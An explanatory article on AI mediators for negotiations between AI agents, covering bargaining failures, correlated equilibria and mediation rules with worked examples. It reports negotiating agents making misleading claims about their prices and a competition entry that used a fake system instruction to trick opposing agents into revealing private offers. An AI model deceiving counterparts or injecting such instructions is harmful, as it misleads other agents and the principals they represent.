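# AI mediators for negotiations between autonomous AI agents

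## What a mediator is, and why AI agents fail to reach deals

An AI mediator is a third AI system that helps AI agents reach an agreement when each agent negotiates for a different principal (the person, firm or state it represents). The mediator is not a party to the dispute, but it changes what the parties know or what they can propose, delegate or verify. The idea draws on mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that would bring about a desired outcome, and on research into why states fight wars that leave both sides poorer.

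AI agents can fail to reach a deal even over the sale of a single good. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), a seller's agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 bargained with a buyer's agent running on GPT-5.1. The good cost the seller 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to the buyer, so any price in between would have left both better off. The buyer's last offer was 26, at which the seller would have gained 3.6 and the buyer 0.6. The seller's agent rejected it, and both sides got nothing.

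This is a bargaining failure, an outcome that leaves every party worse off than some agreement they could have reached. The two limits, 22.4 and 26.6, are the parties' reservation prices, the least the seller will accept and the most the buyer will pay. The range between them is the zone of possible agreement, and its width, here 4.2, is the surplus the two sides can share. Anyone who knew both limits could have proposed 24.5 and given each side 2.1, but normally nobody in the negotiation knows both.

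### How far agent-to-agent bargaining has come

Most negotiations between AI agents end in a deal when one is possible. For *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings. A mutually beneficial price existed for 400 of the listings; for the other 200, the right choice was to walk away. Where a deal was possible, average deal rates ranged from 86% to 98%, depending on the model and whether it was buying or selling.

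Those models are old, but newer ones still miss deals. Erdogan and colleagues included only cases with a profitable price in their bargaining experiment, so every failure to agree was a missed deal. Two GPT-5.1 agents, each told that a profitable price existed but not the other's limit, failed to agree in 30% of negotiations when they could send four messages in total. Two Grok 4.7 agents failed in 20% of negotiations with six messages. Each figure comes from only 30 negotiations, so the percentages are imprecise.

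Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found far fewer failures, with their five models closing between 97.5% and 100% of deals. Their rules made agreement easier. Both sides named a price simultaneously, for up to six rounds, and the trade went through automatically at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask. The price ranges also guaranteed that a price acceptable to both sides existed. The failure rate therefore seems to depend on the rules of the talks at least as much as on the model. This is encouraging for mediation, because adding a third party changes the rules.

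*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, a competition organised from MIT. Participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations with each other. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to win by ruthless tactics. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value for itself because so many of its negotiations ended without a deal.

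Deals seem to fail because an agent refuses to concede or is ready to leave early, rather than because it bargains hard in itself. In the Yale tournament, OpenAI's o3, playing the seller, opened at about three times its cost, far above any other model. It still closed 95.6% of its possible deals and took 77% of the surplus in them, because it then conceded quickly. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest among the buyers but had the lowest deal rate of all.

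Training can produce that refusal. Bergemann and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on recorded negotiations that taught it to hold out for better terms. Its share of the surplus rose, but its deal rate as a seller against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. A further round of reinforcement learning restored the deal rate but lost most of the extra surplus. This was a pilot study, but it points to a real incentive to train agents this way, because a principal choosing an agent will look at the prices it gets, and the deals it failed to make are harder to see.

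AI agents already negotiate deals for real goods. MIT Sloan names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as firms that use them for supplier deals at scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a December 2025 trial, agents traded employees' belongings and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In a sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books. They haggled well, but the market fell short because they knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. A mediator between the agents can't fix this, because the agents don't have the missing information to give it.

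### Payoffs, equilibria and improvements

In game theory, a strategy is a player's plan of action, and a payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for that player. The table shows such a situation as a game of Chicken, in which two agents, A and B, have made conflicting demands and each can yield or insist. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The payoffs come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk.

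| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A insists** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If A insists, B gets −1 by yielding and −10 by insisting, so B yields, and A then has no reason to change. This is one equilibrium, and B insisting while A yields is another. Both insisting is not an equilibrium, but two agents will both insist if each expects the other to yield.

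The game also has an equilibrium in which each agent insists with probability 0.1. An agent's expected score is then −0.1 if it yields and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, which is also −0.1, if it insists, so neither agent gains by switching. The two collide in one game in a hundred on average, and each averages less than the 0 it would get if both always yielded.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Moving from the collision to any other cell of the table is a Pareto improvement. So is moving from no sale to a sale at 24.5 in the trade above.

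Sometimes two players both know of an outcome that is better for both of them and still can't reach it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Clifton's payoffs, the players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0 and leaves the other with −3. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Advising the players to cooperate doesn't help, because neither would follow the advice. Advice can work in Chicken, because a player who expects the other to insist does best to yield.

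### Why parties miss deals that both would prefer

Political scientists have long puzzled over the same problem in war. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so some settlement should always be better for both sides. The standard explanations come from a 1995 article by James Fearon, which Clifton summarises. The parties may have private information and a motive to misstate it, they may be unable to commit to the terms of a settlement, or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide.

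Private information can prevent a deal even in a simple sale. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of a used laptop whose seller would take $900 and whose buyer would pay $1,200. The two settle at $1,050. But the seller could insist it cannot go below $1,100, and the buyer could insist it cannot go above $1,000. Either claim would get the side making it a better price if the other side believed it and gave way, but no price satisfies both. In a companion example, the seller's floor really is $1,100, the buyer's ceiling really is $850, and walking away is correct. The claims sound much the same in both cases, so even an honest one does little to persuade the other side.

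This explanation applies fully to software agents. Miceli-Barone and colleagues recorded a seller's agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that had a reservation price of $1.29 but offered its goods at $1.95 and called this a fair price barely above cost. A judge model scored such statements from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for complete candour against the agent's own interest. Agents that knew both sides' reservation prices when their counterpart did not averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for "misleading but technically true". When the researchers trained a small open model to maximise its profit, it became better at bargaining and less honest.

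AI agents also leak secrets. One of the better entries in the MIT competition, "Inject+Voss", sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction. It asked them to list their offers from opening to best and final, and assured them that the answers would stay hidden. Many human negotiators would dismiss such a request, but it tricked opposing agents into giving up private information.

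Erdogan and colleagues tested whether full disclosure of the numbers helps agents reach deals, and the results are mixed at best. It raised agreement between GPT-5.1 agents from 70% to 93.3% in the four-message talks, but it also made the deals far more lopsided. On a scale where 1 means an equal split, the average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, agents on Claude Opus 5.5 captured 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the others ranked. With exact figures they captured 64.1%, as sellers asked for more, buyers offered less and good trades fell through. Exact information helps an agent find a deal but also helps it extract more from the other side, which is a strong argument for giving the numbers to a neutral third party.

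Inability to commit is a harder case because software can make commitment either easier or more difficult. A party will turn down a good settlement if the other side can later break it without penalty. Clifton expects advanced AI systems to differ from people and states in how credibly they can commit, whether they can modify themselves or create successors, and how well they can model one another. An agent might prove that it will keep its word by letting others inspect its workings, but it can credibly promise very little if its operator can replace it overnight. The issue hardly arises in ordinary commerce, where courts and platforms enforce contracts. It becomes serious when nobody can enforce the deal, or when the promise covers how an agent will behave in situations nobody has listed. More power to commit does not always help, since agents may race to lock in incompatible demands.

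Indivisible stakes are the weakest of the three explanations, for both software and states. Clifton reproduces an argument by the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the stronger country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the weaker. If they draw lots with the same odds instead, they avoid the losses from fighting, so the draw is worth 60 to the stronger country and 40 to the weaker. Clifton imagines the two sides settling the odds with a war simulator that both trust. They must still agree on the odds, and the loser must accept the draw, so the problems of private information and commitment remain. AI agents can usually also add a side payment.

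Fearon's list assumes rational parties, and AI agents are not reliably rational. A seller with a cost of 22.4 gains nothing by turning down a last offer of 26. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake elsewhere in the same experiments. When it knew only its own limit, it tried to accept offers worse than no trade in 8.9% of negotiations. In the Yale tournament, GPT-4.1, selling to o3, agreed to a loss in 11.5% of the cases where no price suited both sides. Clifton also warns that AI systems may run on heuristics that no utility function captures well. A mediator that knows both limits can catch such errors with simple arithmetic, but a mediation scheme that works only if every agent picks its best reply may perform poorly.

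### Five jobs for a third party

MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* lists four roles for AI: negotiating for someone, coaching, supporting a team and mediating. Between AI agents, mediating covers five jobs, which address different causes of failure and require different amounts of trust.

The lightest form of mediation is recommending. In Chicken, a mediator can toss a coin to decide which agent should insist and which should yield, then tell each one privately. Each agent does best to obey if the other obeys, they never collide, and the average payoff is 0. The agents still make every decision themselves, and the mediator needs to know only the payoff table.

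Collecting reports directly addresses the problem of private information. Each agent tells the mediator its limit in confidence, and the mediator decides what to pass on, perhaps only that a workable price exists. But agents may misreport their limits. Suppose the mediator in the failed sale always proposes the midpoint of the two reports. A seller who reports 25 instead of 22.4 raises the price from 24.5 to 25.8, and if both sides distort their reports enough, the deal fails again. As Bergemann and colleagues recall, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that in general no set of rules can secure every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller with private limits while also keeping participation voluntary, making honesty each side's best choice and running without outside money. A mediator can therefore reduce the losses from private information but should not be expected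 to eliminate them.

When agents can't reach a deal because they can't commit to it, the mediator has to do more than talk. It can act for the parties, who delegate their choice to it under a rule published in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule might be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then safe, and if both players do it, they get −1 each instead of −2. Alternatively, the agents can make their own decisions while the mediator verifies that each has bound itself to what it promised, ideally without showing the agent's whole code or strategy to the other side.

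Drafting settlements is the job that most resembles human mediation. The mediator writes a complete proposal, which each party can accept or reject. In a small trial by Erdogan and colleagues, another copy of the negotiating model proposed the trades. When the parties only need to settle a price, this adds little beyond suggesting the midpoint. Drafting helps more when a contract has dozens of terms and the parties would never find the good combinations by trading offers.

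One system can do several of these jobs at once, and a drafter will usually collect private reports before it drafts. It is still useful to consider each job separately when judging a proposed mediator, because a biased or hacked mediator can do a great deal of harm if it holds both sides' secrets or acts on their behalf, but only limited harm if it just makes recommendations.

A mediator differs from an arbitrator and a facilitator. An arbitrator's decision binds the parties once they have agreed to take part, whereas a mediator's proposal binds them only if they accept it. Mediation is closest to arbitration when a party delegates its move to the mediator, because that party must then live with the result. Even then, the party has accepted a published rule for choosing its own action, while an arbitrator rules on the dispute as a whole. A facilitator only passes messages. The simulator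 in the Yale tournament was a facilitator. It carried offers and replies between buyer and seller in the right order and recorded when they had a deal, without changing their messages.

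## Mediators that recommend actions

A mediator that only gives advice can still change the outcome if each agent does best by following the advice when the others do. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced this idea in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974) and gave its standard definition in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). The mediator draws a combination of actions, one for each player, from a probability distribution that everyone knows. It then privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from its advice while the others follow theirs.

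For two players, let p(j, k) be the probability that the mediator advises A to play j and B to play k, and let u(j, k) be A's payoff when they do so. A will follow the advice to play j if, for every other action q,

Σₖ p(j, k) × [u(j, k) − u(q, k)] ≥ 0.

The bracket is what A would lose by switching from j to q when B plays k. The sum weights each loss by the probability that the mediator recommends j to A and k to B. B has a matching condition. These obedience constraints are linear in the probabilities, so for a game small enough to write as a table, a computer can quickly find the best probabilities by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a total subject to linear constraints. Every Nash equilibrium also satisfies the constraints, so the best mediator never does worse than the best equilibrium the players could reach without it.

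### A worked game of Chicken

Aumann's example is a game of Chicken in which the players do well if both swerve, but each would rather drive straight while the other swerves.

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, the game has two equilibria in which one player dares and the other swerves, and a mixed equilibrium in which each player swerves with probability 2/3. Against an opponent who mixes this way, swerving has an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and daring has the same expected payoff, 7 × 2/3 = 14/3. In the mixed equilibrium, both players dare and crash in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of games.

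Suppose that half the time a mediator recommends that both players swerve, a quarter of the time that only A dare, and a quarter of the time that only B dare. If the players obey, they never crash, and each gets an average payoff of 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.25.

A player who hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "swerve", so obeying yields 7 and disobeying yields 6. A player hears "swerve" three quarters of the time, and in two thirds of those cases the other player has heard it too. Swerving then yields an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, and daring yields 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, so the player gains nothing by disobeying.

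This is also the most the mediator can get for the pair. Let s be the probability that it tells both to swerve and t the probability of each one-sided outcome. A player told to swerve will obey only if 6s + 2t ≥ 7s, so s can be at most 2t, and since s + 2t = 1, s can be at most one half. If the mediator recommended mutual swerving more often, a player told to swerve would do better by daring, because the other would be likely enough to swerve. The players would get 6 each if something forced them both to swerve, so each gets 0.75 less without enforcement.

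The recommendations have to be private for the same reason. If both players could see the whole draw, then whenever the mediator told both to swerve, each would dare, knowing the other was about to swerve. A mediator that announces everything can only pick among outcomes that were already equilibria. It could toss a coin to decide who dares, which prevents crashes but pays each player only 4.5 on average, less than the mixed equilibrium. The coin toss was good enough for the Chicken game in the previous section only because mutual yielding there paid no more on average than one-sided yielding. Language-model agents could have trouble keeping the advice secret, because the fake system instruction that worked in the MIT competition might also get them to reveal it.

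### What the mediator lacks, and how far players obey

The mediator in this example cannot enforce anything, has no money to reward or fine the players, and knows nothing about them that they don't know about each other. It contributes only a random draw and the ability to keep each player's half of the result secret from the other. In some cases, the players can replace it with cryptography. The mediator does need the right payoff table, and the players need to believe that it draws at the announced odds and that the other side will follow its recommendation.

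People often follow recommendations, but not always. *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews fifty years of work on the idea, including laboratory tests. In a Chicken experiment by Duffy and Feltovich, subjects followed about 75% of recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not. In an experiment by Bone and colleagues, subjects given private recommendations followed the more cautious one 75% of the time and the more aggressive one 65% of the time, even though the researchers had set the payoffs so that obeying was worth the same in both cases.

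In the game above, two players who independently obeyed the best mediator at those rates, 75% and 65%, would crash in about 11% of games and average about 4.6, which is no better than having no mediator. This is only an illustration, because the experiment used different payoffs and odds, but it shows that a mediator can reliably prevent crashes only if players almost always obey it.

The mediator that is best in theory may also be a poor choice in practice, because a player told to swerve loses nothing by disobeying. In another experiment that Forges and Ray cover, Anbarci and colleagues found that subjects were less likely to follow advice when they lost less by disobeying and when the payoffs were more unequal. Aumann's mediator draws each of the three crash-free outcomes with probability 1/3. It gives each player only 5 on average, but a player told to swerve now expects 4 from obeying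 and 3.5 from daring. That player would still want to swerve even if the other ignored the advice to dare up to one time in three. Giving up 0.25 for this margin seems worthwhile whenever the agents are not fully reliable.

A designer can also test recommendations without assuming that every other agent will obey. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) uses a stricter test than the ordinary one, called sequential obedience, for settings where agents gain from cooperating together. The mediator invites agents to cooperate in some order, and each must be willing to accept even if only the agents invited before it cooperate.

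### Games with many moves

A negotiation lasts many rounds, so a mediator has to plan its advice for every way the talks could go. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) showed that the difficulty of this planning depends on what the mediator can remember. If it can receive and remember messages from all the players, a computer can find the mediator's best strategy in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast in every case, when the mediator remembers only its exchanges with the player it is currently advising.

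Their algorithm adds the mediator to the game as an extra player. It fixes the other players' behaviour as honest and obedient, then looks for the mediator strategy that maximises some goal, such as the total payoff, under the constraint that no player could gain by lying or disobeying. Because the other players' behaviour is fixed, the problem becomes a linear program. When players can stay silent but cannot lie, the program is much smaller, and its size is almost proportional to that of the game.

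Lying affects payoffs as well as computing time. One test game was a simplified version of the board game Sheriff of Nottingham, which models a negotiation between two players. When the players could lie to the mediator, only one pair of payoffs was possible in equilibrium. When they could withhold information but not lie, the mediator could also reach other pairs, none of them worse for either player. In small ridesharing games, however, a mediator with a memory raised payoffs by passing useful information from one player to another. Memory therefore helps most when the mediator has some way to check what players tell it.

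Even a polynomial-time computation can be impractical, because its running time grows with the size of the game, and the game can be enormous. Ten possible messages at each of ten turns make ten billion different conversations, and agents that negotiate in ordinary language can choose from far more than ten messages. In practice, someone would have to limit the negotiation to a small set of moves before a mediator could compute the best advice.

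The timing of a mediator's instructions also matters. A mediator that can't stay connected could give each agent its complete instructions at the start, but this can fail. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Player 1 can stop and take 1.25, or enter a second stage where the two players must coordinate on one of two options, B or S. If both choose B, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose S, these payoffs are reversed, and if their choices differ, both get nothing. When a mediator picks B or S by a fair coin, player 1 gets 1.5 on average by entering, which is better than stopping. But if player 1 sees the full plan in advance and it contains S, entering is worth only 1, so player 1 stops.

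The mediator can avoid this by revealing the coin toss only after player 1 has entered. If it has to hand over the whole plan in advance, it can instead use odds under which the advice to each player never reveals whether that player will do well or badly. Anagnostides and colleagues developed the first efficient algorithm for finding complete plans in games where all players can see the current state, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of players. Even for two players, nobody yet has a comparably efficient method for games with hidden information, which include most negotiations.

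So far we have assumed that the mediator knows the players' payoffs, which is a strong assumption when the principals are rival companies or states. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) removes this assumption for agents that play the same game many times. The mediator offers small payments, infers the agents' preferences from how they respond, and then steers them towards its preferred equilibrium. The agents must learn from experience well enough that in the long run they have little reason to regret their choices, but they don't need to be perfectly rational.

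The average payment per round falls slowly towards zero. The guaranteed bound shrinks with the eighth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes roughly 256 times as many rounds. This approach could work for purchasing agents that deal with each other thousands of times a day, but it offers little for a single high-stakes dispute. The mediator also needs money to make the payments, unlike Aumann's mediator.

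### Large groups and the right to opt out

A mediator's advice can help far more in a game about crowding than in Chicken. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (Mitsche, Saad and Saia, 2013) studies a bar that is unpleasant when it is too empty or too full. In one case that fits the paper's formulas, staying home costs each person 1. Going costs nothing if 90% of people go, 1 if everybody goes and 2.1 if the bar is empty. Without a mediator, the average cost in the best equilibrium is 1, the same as if everyone stayed home.

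The best mediator sends a random 90% of people to the bar in eleven cases out of twelve and tells everybody to stay home in the twelfth. This cuts the average cost to 0.175, compared with 0.1 if someone could give orders. The twelfth case makes the advice credible, because a person told to stay home knows there is nearly a 50% chance that the bar is empty, and that risk is just enough to keep them from going. By changing the numbers, Mitsche and colleagues could make the ratio of the cost without a mediator to the cost with one as large as they liked.

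In a real crowd, though, the mediator has to ask people what they want, and they can refuse to answer. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) explains why the obvious approach fails. Suppose a navigation app collects every driver's destination, computes an equilibrium and tells each driver which road to take. Once a driver has joined, following the advice is a best reply. But the driver may do better by not joining or by giving a false destination, because one missing or false report could make the app choose a completely different traffic pattern.

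One solution is to require joint differential privacy, which means that changing one player's report can only slightly change the odds of what the mediator recommends to everybody else. If a player opts out, the others therefore behave almost as they would have anyway, and the recommended action was already close to the best response to that behaviour. Opting out can therefore gain the player very little. The main use of privacy here is to leave players little incentive to manipulate the mediator, though it also protects their information.

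The result concerns large games, in which one player's action has little effect on anyone else's payoff. It holds for all such games if the mediator can verify the reports of players who join. If players can lie in their reports, Kearns and colleagues prove it for congestion games, such as traffic, where a player's payoff depends on how many others choose the same option. In both cases, a player may gain slightly by disobeying the mediator, but this gain shrinks toward zero as the number of players grows. The mediator doesn't need to know how preferences are distributed in the population, and it makes no payments.

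This fits a marketplace with thousands of AI agents quite well. It does little for two agents in a dispute, because each agent's report is half of what the mediator knows, so the mediator can't make either report's influence negligible.

### Where recommendations don't help

Advice cannot help in some conflicts. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player would follow advice to cooperate, so the obedience constraint fails if the mediator recommends cooperation with any positive probability. To cooperate, the players have to delegate their decisions or bind themselves instead.

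The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of several games in which recommendations can't improve on Nash equilibrium. Forges and Ray note that the same is true of two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It is also true of a standard model of competition between firms that choose how much to produce, with linear demand and constant costs. Recommendations help when players want to coordinate but could do so in more than one way.

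Even in Chicken, the players have to agree on which equilibrium the mediator should recommend. Suppose it tells both to swerve 40% of the time, only A to dare 40% of the time, and only B to dare 20% of the time. Both players still do best to obey, but A now averages 5.6 and B only 4.6. The mediator could even tell A to dare and B to swerve every time, for payoffs of 7 and 2, and B would still obey. Obedience therefore doesn't show that a mediator is fair, or even useful. Mitsche and colleagues cite work by Bradonjic and colleagues showing that in a game with two players and two strategies each, the worst correlated equilibrium can be twice as bad for the players overall as the worst Nash equilibrium, and that in larger games there is no limit to how many times worse it can be.

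Players rarely have identical positions, which would make equal odds an obvious choice, and there may be no common scale for comparing what a deal is worth to two different principals. The large-group mediators of Kearns and colleagues don't solve this problem, because they guarantee only that the players reach some approximate equilibrium and give the designer no control over which one. Two agents that want different odds have to negotiate over the mediator before it can help them, and that negotiation can fail for the same reasons as any other.

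## Mediators that collect private reports

To recommend good actions, a mediator has to know what each outcome is worth to each party. When this information is private, the mediator has to ask for it, and either party may lie to get better terms. The mediator therefore needs an incentive-compatible rule for turning reports into proposals, meaning one under which each party does best by telling the truth.

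Any result that a mediation procedure can achieve, however many rounds of talks it has, can also be achieved by a rule that gives agents no reason to lie. Economists call this the revelation principle. Suppose that in some procedure each agent does best by lying in a particular way. A designer could build those lies into the procedure, so that it takes an honest report, distorts it just as the agent would have, and then carries on as before. The agents now have no reason to lie, and the outcome is the same. A designer therefore needs to consider only rules under which agents do best by being honest, and if none of these can achieve some result, no other procedure can either.

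### A dispute over a pie

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, worked out the best rule for mediating a dispute that can end in war. Two parties contest a pie of size 1, which shrinks to θ if they fight. Each party is strong with probability q and weak otherwise, and only the party itself knows which. When two equally strong parties fight, each expects θ/2. When a strong party fights a weak one, the strong party expects a share p of what is left, worth pθ, and the weak party expects the rest, (1 − p)θ. The paper is about states, but the model could also describe a contract dispute between two firms, where the pie is the money at stake, war is a lawsuit, and a strong party is one with a good case.

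In this example, θ = 0.7, p = 1 and q = 1/2, so war destroys 30% of the pie, a strong party always beats a weak one, and each party is equally likely to be strong or weak. The table shows a party's expected payoff from fighting.

| | Against a weak opponent | Against a strong opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak party** | 0.35 | 0 |
| **Strong party** | 0.7 | 0.35 |

A strong party that knows nothing about its opponent expects 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.525 from fighting, so it will reject an equal split. When both parties are strong, this is a bargaining failure, because each gets 0.35 from war and would have got 0.5 from the split. Proposing an equal split without any talks would lead to war unless both parties were weak, so in 75% of cases. The best single proposal gives one side 0.7 and the other 0.3, and still leads to war in the 50% of cases where the second side is strong.

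### The mediator's rule

The mediator asks each party in private whether it is strong or weak. If both say weak, the mediator proposes an equal split. If only one says strong, it proposes 0.7 for that party and 0.3 for the other with probability 0.625, and an equal split otherwise. If both say strong, it proposes an equal split half the time and otherwise quits, in which case the parties fight. They also fight if either rejects a proposal. Both know the rule in advance, but neither sees the other's report.

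If the parties are honest and accept the mediator's proposals, war happens only when both are strong and the mediator quits. The probability of war is 1/4 × 1/2, or 12.5%.

To check that honesty pays, let m be the average share that a strong party gets against a weak one. Here m = 0.625 × 0.7 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.625, which happens to equal the probability of the unequal proposal. Let h be the probability that the mediator makes a proposal after two strong reports, here 0.5. A weak party will tell the truth if

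(1 − q) × ½ + q × (1 − m) ≥ (1 − q) × m + q × [h × ½ + (1 − h) × (1 − p)θ].

The left side is the weak party's payoff from honesty, and the right side is its payoff from claiming to be strong. In the example, both sides equal 0.4375. Against a weak opponent, the lie raises the party's average share from 0.5 to 0.625. Against a strong opponent, it lowers the average by the same amount, from 0.375 to 0.25, because the mediator may quit and leave the weak party to lose a war.

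A strong party also has to prefer mediation to going straight to war. This is its participation constraint:

(1 − q) × m + q × [h × ½ + (1 − h) × θ/2] ≥ (1 − q) × pθ + q × θ/2.

Here both sides equal 0.525. The conditions for the other two temptations also hold. A weak party would get only 0.175 by refusing mediation. A strong party that pretended to be weak would do best to fight regardless of what the mediator proposed, which again gives it 0.525.

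These formulas assume that the parties fight only when both are strong. In the full problem, the mediator can also quit after other reports, but Hörner and colleagues prove that it shouldn't for these numbers.

### Why the mediator hides weakness

A mediator can't force anyone to accept a proposal, so each party must also be willing to accept it after seeing it. A strong party offered 0.7 has no reason to fight, because it can't get more from a war. But a strong party that knew its opponent was weak would reject an equal split and fight for 0.7.

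The rule works because a strong party offered an equal split can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. Out of 16 disputes involving a given strong party, the opponent is weak in eight on average, and the mediator proposes an equal split in three of those. The opponent is strong in the other eight, and the mediator proposes an equal split in four. So when the mediator proposes an equal split, the opponent is weak with probability 3/7 and strong with probability 4/7. The strong party's expected payoff from fighting is then 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, the same as it gets from the proposal, so it has no reason to refuse.

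This is obfuscation, the deliberate choice of recommendations that do not reveal what the other party reported. The mediator has to keep the reports secret, but it doesn't have to lie, because it has published the rule and makes no statement about the opponent. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani's working-paper version of *Mediation and Peace* (2011) contrasts this with the common belief that a good mediator gives the parties credible reports about each other. In their model, a mediator that always gave such reports would cause more wars.

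If the parties instead report directly to each other, a strong party knows when it faces a weak one and won't take less than 0.7, so m rises from 0.625 to 0.7. Weak parties then gain more by claiming to be strong, and only a greater risk of war can deter them. In the best truthful equilibrium, two parties that both claim to be strong settle only 20% of the time, so war occurs in 1/4 × 0.8 = 20% of all disputes.

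The constraints show why secrecy makes this difference. With the example's numbers, the weak party's truth-telling constraint becomes m ≤ 0.75 − 0.25h, and the strong party's participation constraint becomes m ≥ 0.7 − 0.15h. Both can hold only if h is at most 0.5, and when h is 0.5, m must be 0.625. In direct talks m must be at least 0.7, so the truth-telling constraint limits h to at most 0.2.

The general formulas of Hörner and colleagues give the same figures. They depend on λ = q/(1 − q), the odds that a party is strong, and γ = (pθ − ½)/(½ − θ/2), the ratio of what a strong party gains by fighting a weak one to what it loses by fighting a strong one. Here λ = 1 and γ = 4/3, so h = (2λ − γ)/(λ(γ + 1 − λ)) = 0.5 with a mediator and h = (2λ − γ)/(λ(γ + 2)) = 0.2 in direct talks.

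More information can do harm in other models of conflict too. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) considers what happens when only one party learns more. If the two sides start out almost equally well informed, the extra information makes peace more likely. But from some unequal starting points, even a tiny improvement in one side's information makes peace less likely, so a mediator that passes on what it hears won't always help.

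### Why an arbitrator does no better

An arbitrator doesn't need to hide anything, because its decision is binding. In the example, the best arbitrator always gives a strong party 0.625 against a weak one. The strong party would rather fight at that point, but it no longer has the choice. The arbitrator still has to let two strong parties fight half the time, so the risk of war is 12.5%, the same as with the mediator.

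| | Strong party's share against a weak one | Two strong parties fight | Overall risk of war | Strong party's payoff | Weak party's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct talks** | 0.7 | 80% | 20% | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| **Mediator** | 0.7 or 0.5, on average 0.625 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.525 | 0.4375 |
| **Arbitrator** | 0.625 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.525 | 0.4375 |

Hörner and colleagues prove that the mediator and the arbitrator are equally effective throughout their model. Like the mediator, the arbitrator needs strong parties to join and weak parties to be honest, and those two requirements alone limit h to 0.5. Enforcement would help only if the mediator had trouble getting strong parties to accept 0.625 on average, and obfuscation solves that problem.

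The result is encouraging for disputes between AI agents that no court can settle, but the working paper concedes that it might depend on there being only two types of party. If parties varied in strength by many degrees, the mediator would have more information to hide.

The table also shows that only weak parties gain from the mediator. A strong party gets 0.54 from the best direct talks but 0.525 from mediation. The participation constraint allows this because it compares mediation only with war. In the working paper, Hörner and colleagues also let parties who already know their own strength choose between the mediator and direct talks. They found equilibria in which both always accept the mediator and others in which mediation never takes place. Whether a strong agent will use a mediator presumably depends on how badly it expects the talks to go if it refuses.

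The optimal rule also has no margin for error, since a weak party gains nothing by being honest and a strong party gains nothing by accepting an equal split. Making the mediator quit 60% of the time instead of 50% would raise the risk of war to 15%. Even then, the rule could make honesty better than lying by only about 0.005 of the pie while making a strong party better off with mediation than with war by about half that amount. Such small margins matter in practice. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020), Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila found that deviations that only slightly reduced human subjects' payoffs caused significantly more conflict.

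### The commitment to quit

Quitting when both parties say they are strong discourages weak parties from lying. It can seem perverse, because the mediator knows that each would accept an equal split and that war would leave each with only 0.35. But if the mediator always proposed the split, a weak party could claim to be strong at no risk. With the rest of the rule above unchanged, the lie would give it an expected 0.5 × 0.625 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5625, compared with 0.4375 for the truth. Every weak party would then claim to be strong, and the mediator would learn nothing from the reports.

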